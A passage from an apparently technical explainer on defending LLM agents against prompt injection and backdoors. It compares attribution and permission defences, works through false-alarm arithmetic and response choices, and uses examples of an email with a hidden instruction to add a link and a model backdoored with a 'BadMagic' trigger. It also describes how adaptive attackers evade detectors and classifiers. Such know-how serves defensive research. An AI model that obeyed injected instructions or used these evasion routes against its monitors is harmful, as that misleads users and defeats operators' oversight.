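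The attacks that MELON missed matter more for Example B. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 of them and found that 73% achieved their goal through the text of the response, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON checks only tool calls, so it would miss a link at the end of a summary. It would also miss a link in the body of an email to the right person. To detect forced text, an operator would have to search the masked output for the near-certain string. That should handle all three rows of the invented example correctly, provided the neutral request doesn't lead the model to print the link anyway. For example, a summary of an invitation might include its registration link without anyone asking.

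### Comparing the user's influence with the email's

CausalArmor uses both removals. Before an agent takes a sensitive action, it compares the support from the user's request with the support from each piece of untrusted text. It flags a piece $S$ if

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

where the bars mean support per token and $\tau$ sets how strict the test is. At the default of zero, the user's request has to have at least as much influence as any outside text. A third model then removes instructions from the flagged text, and the agent tries again. In a simulated shop whose attacker could read the conversation and adapt to it, this reduced attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Task completion without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and response time rose by 38%.

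The rule would flag the third row of the invented example, since 3.06 is greater than 0.30. Ahad and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They built 24 cases in which the user had authorised an action, such as the transfer to Alice. They kept the action and its effect the same and changed only whether a required value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. All 24 cases looked more like attacks when the value came from the tool, and this was true with both models used for scoring.

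On average, this harmless change shifted the score by about twice the difference between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. With the threshold set to avoid all false alarms, the score flagged only 25% of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other. The cases were few and artificial, and Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct CausalArmor's measure because they couldn't obtain the code, so these figures aren't error rates for a live service. But the results show that a score can accurately measure where a value came from and still be wrong about whether the action was authorised.

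AgentWatcher had related problems in their tests. When outside text conflicted with the user's instruction, it flagged all 24 authorised actions and all 24 unauthorised ones. On a separate set of 200 inputs, it cut attack success from 16% to zero, but task completion fell from 60% to 28%. Wang, Zou and colleagues had reported a fall of only two percentage points on AgentDojo, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on how the operator connects AgentWatcher to the agent.

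### Keeping the information and removing the command

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the force of an outside instruction while keeping the facts around it. When an agent proposes an action, a second run receives the same history with the outside text rewritten. Structured commands become plain descriptions, and direct address becomes reported speech. For example, an order to send a report becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone should send it. If the second run proposes an identical action, the system allows the original. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, a separate model judges whether the original action is consistent with the user's task. If the second run doesn't use that tool, the system blocks the action.

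Rewriting the tool result suits the case of Alice's account number better than removing the whole result, because the number survives the rewriting. On AgentDojo, AttriGuard cut the average success rate of four standard attacks from 16.9% to zero on Gemini 2.5 and from 15.5% to zero on Llama-3.3-70B. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. Responses took about three times as long with AttriGuard.

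He and colleagues also let an attacker who knew the defence try up to 200 versions of each injection on 61 cases. On Gemini, 82% of these attacks succeeded against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard. MELON's low attack rates are therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who can practise against it. Such an attacker could, for example, write an injection that applies only when the prompt contains the user's real task.

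However, He and colleagues excluded attacks that work through text alone and tasks in which the user hands control to an outside document. Those two kinds of case caused most of MELON's misses and all of its false alarms. In Ahad and colleagues' 24 matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It did better in complete runs of 14 more natural tasks, where unauthorised outcomes under conflicting instructions fell from 24.3% to 2.9%.

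Rewriting might also help with Example B. A model given "The text states that a link should be added" may be less likely to add the link, though it could still mention it when summarising the email. Nobody appears to have tested rewriting on forced text.

### Deciding what the user allowed before reading the email

The methods described so far infer whether an action was permitted from what influenced it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) sets out the permissions first. A model that sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools lists the actions the task requires and the permitted source of each value. Ordinary software then checks every proposed action against the list. If the user asks to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the account may come from that bill, but not from another message the agent reads. If the task needs an action that isn't on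 the list, a separate model decides whether to add it.

ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero, and lowered task completion by 2.0 percentage points when there was no attack. In a smaller timing test, an agent with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected one. ToolFence still relies on the sources the user names, so anyone who can edit the bill can redirect the payment.

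An operator could adapt this approach to text. Before the model reads the email in Example B, a separate model would list what the user wants, in this case a summary based on the email. A link that the email tells the model to add isn't part of that request. In Example C, the list would contain the exact sentence. It would be hard to decide whether a link is a reasonable part of a summary, since users don't spell out everything they expect.

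### When the string isn't in the input

If neither the string nor a disguised version of it appears in the input, the model must have learned the wording in training. This applies to both "Canberra" in Example A and the backdoored refusal in Example D. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to change the prompt in several ways and see what the output depends on. A single deletion isn't enough, because "Canberra" should disappear when "Australia" is deleted, and the refusal should disappear when the trigger is deleted.

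| Change to the prompt | Example A | Example D |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question and keep its meaning | "Canberra" again | Refusal again if the trigger survives |
| Ask about France instead | "Paris" | The same refusal if the trigger remains |
| Remove words that don't affect the meaning | "Canberra" again | Refusal disappears when the trigger does |

A genuine refusal can look somewhat like Example D, because it may disappear when the operator removes the one word that made the request dangerous. Someone has to judge whether that word was a good reason to refuse. A backdoor can also look like Example A. If an attacker has trained a model to answer "Sydney" whenever someone asks for Australia's capital, the model will still answer "Sydney" when the question is reworded and "Paris" when asked about France, just as it would if it were recalling a memorised fact.

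Access to the model's internal state doesn't solve this. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifiers scored up to 0.96 out of 1, averaged over the two classes. But a memorised fact and a backdoor's output both come from training, so such a classifier would presumably put them in the same class.

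The training data can reveal more, if the operator has it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds exact matches between a model's output and its complete training data, including the data for later fine-tuning. It works for the OLMo models, whose training data is available to search. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested a rebuilt version of the tool on 192 passages copied from training data, and it found the source document every time. A match alone doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a backdoor's target also appears in the training data, so the operator has to read the matching documents. "Canberra" should appear as Australia's capital in many unrelated texts, whereas the refusal in Example D should appear in fine-tuning examples that all contain "BadMagic". A company that fine-tuned a model itself can at least search its own examples, even if the original model's training data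 is secret.

For a factual claim, the operator can also consult an independent source, one that an attacker couldn't have changed through the prompt or the model. For Australia's capital, an official government page would be enough. Asking the same model again isn't an independent check, and neither is comparing the answer with the retrieved documents that may have caused it. The same applies to contact details, so someone who received the Gemini warning could look up the support number on Google's official website instead of calling the number in the summary.

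If the answer is wrong, the operator can search the prompt for the cause. *TracLLM* (2025) starts from a wrong answer found by a user or a fact-checking system and traces it back to the text that led to it. If the tracing finds nothing in the prompt, "Sydney" could come from a backdoor or from an error the model picked up from ordinary training data. A refusal like the one in Example D usually contains no claim to check, so the operator has to rely on changing the prompt or searching the training data.

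## Judging the false-alarm rate and choosing a response

Tracing the source of a flagged output takes time, so an operator needs to know how many alarms to expect and how many will be real. Both numbers depend on the detector's error rates and on how rare attacks are.

### What a 5% false positive rate means in use

Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Pang and colleagues reported that DualSentinel had an average true-positive rate of 96.5% and false-positive rate of 4.98% on Qwen2.5 models with the Alpaca dataset. At those rates, it would catch about 96 of the attacks and flag about 49,800 benign requests, so about one alarm in 517 would be real. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than 1,600 hours to check them all.

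If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Half of the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal. With one attack per 10,000 requests, this requires an FPR of

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.965}{0.9999} \approx 0.0097\%$$

or roughly 0.01%, about 500 times lower than DualSentinel's average. Raising the TPR to 100% would catch three or four more attacks but barely change the precision.

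The table shows the share of alarms that would be real at a TPR of 96.5%.

| Attacks | FPR 4.98% | FPR 0.5% | FPR 0.05% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 66% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 16% | 66% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 16% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 9% |

Published tests contain a far higher share of attacks than most services would see. Half of the prompts in the ConfGuard tests by Wang and colleagues contained a trigger. At ConfGuard's average detection and false-alarm rates on UltraChat, about 95% of the alarms in such a test would be real. If only one request in 10,000 were an attack, 0.2% of the alarms would be real.

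Operators seldom know how common attacks are, and they can't infer it from the number of alarms. In a million requests, 100 attacks would add about 90 alarms to the 49,800 false ones, but the number of false alarms would vary by about 220 (one standard deviation) from chance alone. Reading a random sample of alarms is more informative, but even a sample of 500 would have a 38% chance of including no real attack.

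Before an alarm, the odds that a request is an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by TPR/FPR, which is about 19, and raises them to 1 to 516. To reach even odds, the operator needs further evidence that is about 516 times as common among real alarms as among false ones.

### How deployed classifiers compare

Anthropic has published figures for classifiers that look for dangerous subject matter, such as chemical weapons. The figures give an idea of how many interventions the operator of a large service will accept, but they don't show how well an entropy detector could perform.

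| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% | Refused requests |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 | 0.05% | Requests the system would refuse |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered |

The first two figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It tested the newer system in a "shadow deployment", in which the system scored a month of live traffic without affecting users. The 0.05% refusal rate includes real attacks, so it is roughly an upper limit on the FPR. It is about a hundredth of DualSentinel's average FPR. But if a million requests included 100 attacks, an FPR of 0.05% would still produce about 500 false alarms.

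The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A session can contain many requests, so a rate per session looks higher than a rate per request. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

A false alarm on Fable 5 also inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. At launch, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests, and the user received a notice. Anthropic deliberately blocked some requests that were probably harmless because it considered a miss much worse than a false alarm. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, a retrained classifier reduced the number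 of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic later chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, explaining that the model was more capable. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong safeguards in both fields for the latest version.

A false-alarm rate can be low on average but high for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates at the same level of protection. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a similar pattern for Fable 5, whose score on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest part, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. An entropy detector could likewise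 have a low overall rate and still raise false alarms on most requests for exact quotations.

### How many benign requests to test

A test with no false alarms doesn't show that the FPR is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,000 benign requests could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 false alarms per million benign requests. This limit applies to DualSentinel's FPR of 0% for GPT-4o on XSum if the test used 1,000 benign samples. The four FPRs that Pang and colleagues report for OpenAI models are all multiples of 0.4%, so the test could also have used 250 samples, which would raise the limit to 1.2%.

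Showing that the FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign requests without a single false alarm. Each false alarm raises the number needed.

| False alarms found | Benign requests needed to show an FPR below 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

Testing more attacks doesn't make the benign sample larger. For Qwen2.5-14B on Alpaca, Pang and colleagues list an FPR of 3% for all four injection methods. The model was the same and benign prompts contain no injection, so the four entries amount to one measurement. Wang and colleagues had 500 test examples for UltraChat. If half of them were clean, an observed FPR of 5% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 8%.

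The calculation also assumes a random sample of independent requests. If all 30,000 requests come from one customer's template, the detector may flag all or none of them, and the result will be weak evidence about the false-alarm rate for other customers.

At one attack per 10,000 requests, a random sample of 30,000 would contain about three attacks. Someone therefore has to read every flagged case, because counting a caught attack as a false alarm would overstate the FPR, and dismissing a false alarm as a probable attack would understate it. The reviewer should judge each case by who supplied the wording and ignore the detector's score.

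### Why the rates of two checks can't be multiplied

Adding a second check can reduce false alarms if the system raises an alarm only when both checks flag a request. If each check flags 5% of benign requests and their mistakes are independent, both will flag 0.25% of benign requests (5% × 5%). Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both checks fail on factual questions.

Suppose 5% of benign requests have only one acceptable answer, such as a settled fact or a sentence the user dictated. Each check wrongly flags 90% of these requests and 0.5% of all others, so each has an overall FPR of about 5%. Even if the two checks are independent within each group, their combined rate is

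$$0.05 \times 0.9^2 + 0.95 \times 0.005^2 \approx 4.05\%$$

That makes about 40,500 false alarms per million benign requests instead of 2,500. The second check removes nearly all the mistakes on ordinary requests, but most of the mistakes were on the other kind of request.

The correct calculation is the one for task flipping, which multiplies the first check's FPR by the survival rate $s_b$. DualSentinel's 4.98% already includes both factors. If the first check flags 5% of benign requests and the target for the combined rate is 0.01%, at most 0.2% of the false alarms can survive the second check. To show this, an operator needs about 1,500 false alarms, none of which survive, and must run about 30,000 benign requests to collect them. Running the second check on only those 1,500 saves computation, but the first check still has to run on all 30,000.

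A second check is useful if it fails on different requests from the first. For example, repeated sampling won't clear a flagged sentence that the user dictated, but searching the user's message will. Cunningham and colleagues compared two separate classifier models with a probe, a small detector that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The probe's scores matched a classifier's less closely than the two classifiers' scores matched each other, and combining the probe with a classifier gave the best protection. This result concerns missed attacks, because they measured it on jailbreak attempts. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests, so its effect on false alarms needs a separate test.

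Requiring both checks to agree can also lose attacks. Cunningham and colleagues instead combined the two scores for requests that the probe had flagged:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

With this formula, strong evidence from one detector can make up for weaker evidence from the other. An operator could similarly combine the length of a near-certain run with the result of a source search, using weights chosen on validation data.

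### Validating the complete detector

The test should cover the whole system, including the rules for dismissing alarms.

1. **Set a limit for the overall FPR and divide it among task types.** The overall rate is the sum of each type's FPR multiplied by its share of traffic. If dictated text makes up 1% of requests and has an FPR of 5%, it contributes 0.05 percentage points, five times a limit of 0.01%.
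2. **Choose a threshold for each type.** The benign baseline from live traffic provides the data. To flag about 0.1% of 10,000 code answers, the operator would set the threshold just below the ten longest runs.
3. **Fix the thresholds and test them on new requests.** Reusing the requests from step 2 would make the FPR look too low, because the operator chose the thresholds to suit them.
4. **Test the difficult benign cases separately.** Combining them with ordinary chat would hide their failures in the average.
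5. **Run the attacks with the same thresholds.** The attacks should include short and long strings, alone and after a normal answer, and from both backdoors and injections.
6. **Run the detector on live traffic without acting on its alarms.** This shows how many interventions users would have faced.

The difficult benign cases should include at least these groups.

| Group | Examples to include |
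|---|---|
| Definitive factual questions | One-word answers, full-sentence answers and standard definitions |
| Code and JSON | Licence headers, common templates and fixed field names |
| Quotations | Famous passages and clauses copied from a supplied document |
| Dictated text | Sentences, links and commands that the user asked for |
| Refusals | Genuine refusals in the model's usual wording |

Some of the dictated strings should be identical to strings in the attack set, as in the proposed test of task flipping.

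A separate threshold for JSON answers can still miss short links. If the longest runs in these answers have more than 40 tokens, a threshold high enough to ignore them will also miss a 15-token link. It would be better to exempt the known field names or search for the source of every link. The application should also set the task label itself. If the detector guessed the label from the output, an attacker could disguise a malicious string as JSON to get the higher threshold.

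The final step matters because live traffic can differ from any test set. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On production traffic, two systems with thresholds chosen this way refused less, 0.073% and 0.038%, but the rate could be higher than in testing for a service that gets more factual questions or code than its test set contains.

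### Testing with attackers who know the rule

The published detection rates for ConfGuard and DualSentinel come from tests in which the attackers didn't try to avoid detection. A more demanding test would give the attackers the thresholds, the added instruction and the rules for checking sources, and let them try repeatedly. An attempt should count as a success only if the system raises no alarm and the output still does what the attacker wanted, so a link that avoids detection but no longer leads anywhere would count as a failure.

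Avoiding a detector can worsen the answers an attacker gets from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond with two jailbreaks that split up a request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. For forced text, the equivalent measurement is how often the model still produces a usable string after the attacker changes the wording to avoid a long run of near-certain tokens.

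The report should also state how much effort the attackers made. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against Cunningham and colleagues' final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. That is a rate of 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the oldest system in the study. But a rate based on one discovery is very uncertain. As a rough guide, the true rate could be more than five times higher, which would put it above the older system's rate.

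Test results also depend on who the attackers are. In a paid testing programme for an earlier two-stage version, no participant found a universal jailbreak, one that worked for all of the target questions. Experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

If the operator changes the detector to stop a successful attack, they must rerun the benign tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier trained to stop a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

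### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes benign users. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $H$ the harm from a successful attack, $e$ the share of that harm the response prevents, and $c$ its cost to a benign user. The operator should respond if

$$p \times e \times H > (1-p) \times c$$

Suppose a malicious link wastes two hours of a victim's time, and a question about the link takes a benign user 10 seconds. The time lost to the link is 720 times the time spent on the question, so at odds of one real case to 516 false alarms, asking is worthwhile if it always prevents the harm. If half of the victims accept the link anyway, the ratio falls to 360 and asking is no longer worthwhile. People who see hundreds of unnecessary warnings for every real one may well start accepting them without reading.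 Blocking the whole answer delays a benign user by perhaps 10 minutes, so the ratio is only 12, far too low to justify blocking.

The operator can improve the odds by responding only when a flagged run contains a link, command or phone number that the user neither supplied nor requested. If 80% of the caught attacks and 2% of the false alarms meet this condition, about 77 attacks and 1,000 benign requests remain, so the odds that a remaining run is an attack are about 1 to 13. Asking is then clearly worthwhile, even if it prevents only half the harm, but blocking the whole answer is still not quite justified.

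Higher stakes can justify blocking on weak evidence. If an agent is about to run a command that could lose a company 500 hours of work, the potential loss is 3,000 times a 10-minute delay, so blocking is worthwhile even at the original odds of 1 to 516.

| Response | Cost when the alarm is false | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Storage and some loss of privacy | Entropy is the only evidence and the text can do little harm |
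| Run another check | Delay and computation | The result could change the decision |
| Withhold a link or command | The user loses part of the answer or has to request it | Outside text supplied both the string and the instruction to print it |
| Ask the user | An interruption | The user would know whether they wanted the string |
| Block | The user loses the whole answer or action | The evidence is strong, or the harm would be severe and hard to reverse |

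**Logging** gives the operator cases to review, but it doesn't protect the person who receives the output. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. The operator should also keep a random sample of outputs that raised no alarm, because a log of alarms contains no missed attacks. Grouping alarms by their near-certain text saves reviewers time, since thousands may contain the same disclaimer. It can also expose a backdoor if the same odd sentence appears in answers to unrelated requests.

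**Running another check** lets the first one be sensitive without inconveniencing many users. In the shadow deployment by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the requests that reached the second check would have passed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar arrangement in Claude Opus 5. A probe checks every request, a second model judges those it flags, and a weaker model answers if necessary. The checks cover files, search results and connected tools, so text the user has never seen can trigger them.

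**Withholding a link or command** preserves the rest of the answer. The application should remove the string before displaying the text or passing it to a tool, because an agent could still act on a string that is only hidden on screen.

**Asking the user** works best when the question identifies the source of the instruction. "This email contains an instruction to add a link to example.com. Show the link?" tells the user more than a general security warning. The application should write the question itself and display the address as plain text, because a model following an injected instruction might describe the link as safe.

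**Blocking** an action may be the only safe option when an agent works unattended. If the action can wait, the agent can hold it for review and continue with other work.

### The four examples from alarm to decision

The table shows how the whole procedure applies to each example, assuming the target strings in B, C and D are long enough to trigger the first check.

| Step | A: capital of Australia | B: injected link | C: exact sentence for the user | D: backdoored refusal |
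|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | "Canberra" may trigger DualSentinel's short-output rule | Near-certain run after the summary | Near-certain run | Near-certain run |
| Re-run with a changed task | "Canberra" may return | The link may return | The sentence may return | The refusal probably returns |
| Source of the wording | Training | The email | The user | Training |
| Source of the instruction | The user's question | Hidden text in the email | The user | The trigger |
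| Deciding evidence | Asking about France gives "Paris", and an official source confirms "Canberra" | The link disappears when the operator deletes the hidden instruction | The user's message contains the sentence and the request to print it | The refusal disappears without "BadMagic", and the tampered training examples contain both |
| Harm if it's an attack | Usually small | A visit to a malicious site | Depends on what happens to the sentence | Loss of service, and possibly other hidden behaviour |
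| **Decision** | **Deliver the answer and log the alarm** | **Deliver the summary, withhold the link and tell the user** | **Deliver the sentence and log the alarm** | **Withhold the refusal, use another model and stop using the backdoored one** |

On most services, the alarm in Example A doesn't justify checking an official source. An operator could exempt very short answers that contain no link, command or contact details. This would let through a backdoor that answers "Sydney", but entropy can't identify that backdoor anyway. A service where one-word answers control payments or medical decisions should check them against an independent source whether or not an alarm goes off.

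The decision in Example B depends on who asked for the link. If the user asked for the registration link from an invitation, the application should deliver it. If the request was unclear, as in "summarise this and include anything I need", the application should ask the user. The operator should also keep the email and search for other messages with the same hidden instruction.

Example C is safe to deliver only if the message came from the user. If an attacker could alter messages in transit, the application can compare the prompt with the copy on the user's device, as long as it doesn't use the same connection to do so. If another program would run the sentence as a command, the application should also ask the user for confirmation.

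Example D requires separate decisions about the answer and the model. A clean model can answer the user's request immediately, because a backdoor affects only models trained on it. Switching models might not help with Example B, because the new model could also follow the instructions in the email.

A single unexplained refusal is too little evidence to withdraw a model. The operator should first check whether other alarms involve the same refusal, find what their prompts have in common, and test whether removing that shared element restores a normal answer. A confirmed backdoor justifies withdrawing the model even if its trigger is rare, because the same tampering may have added other triggers that nobody has found.
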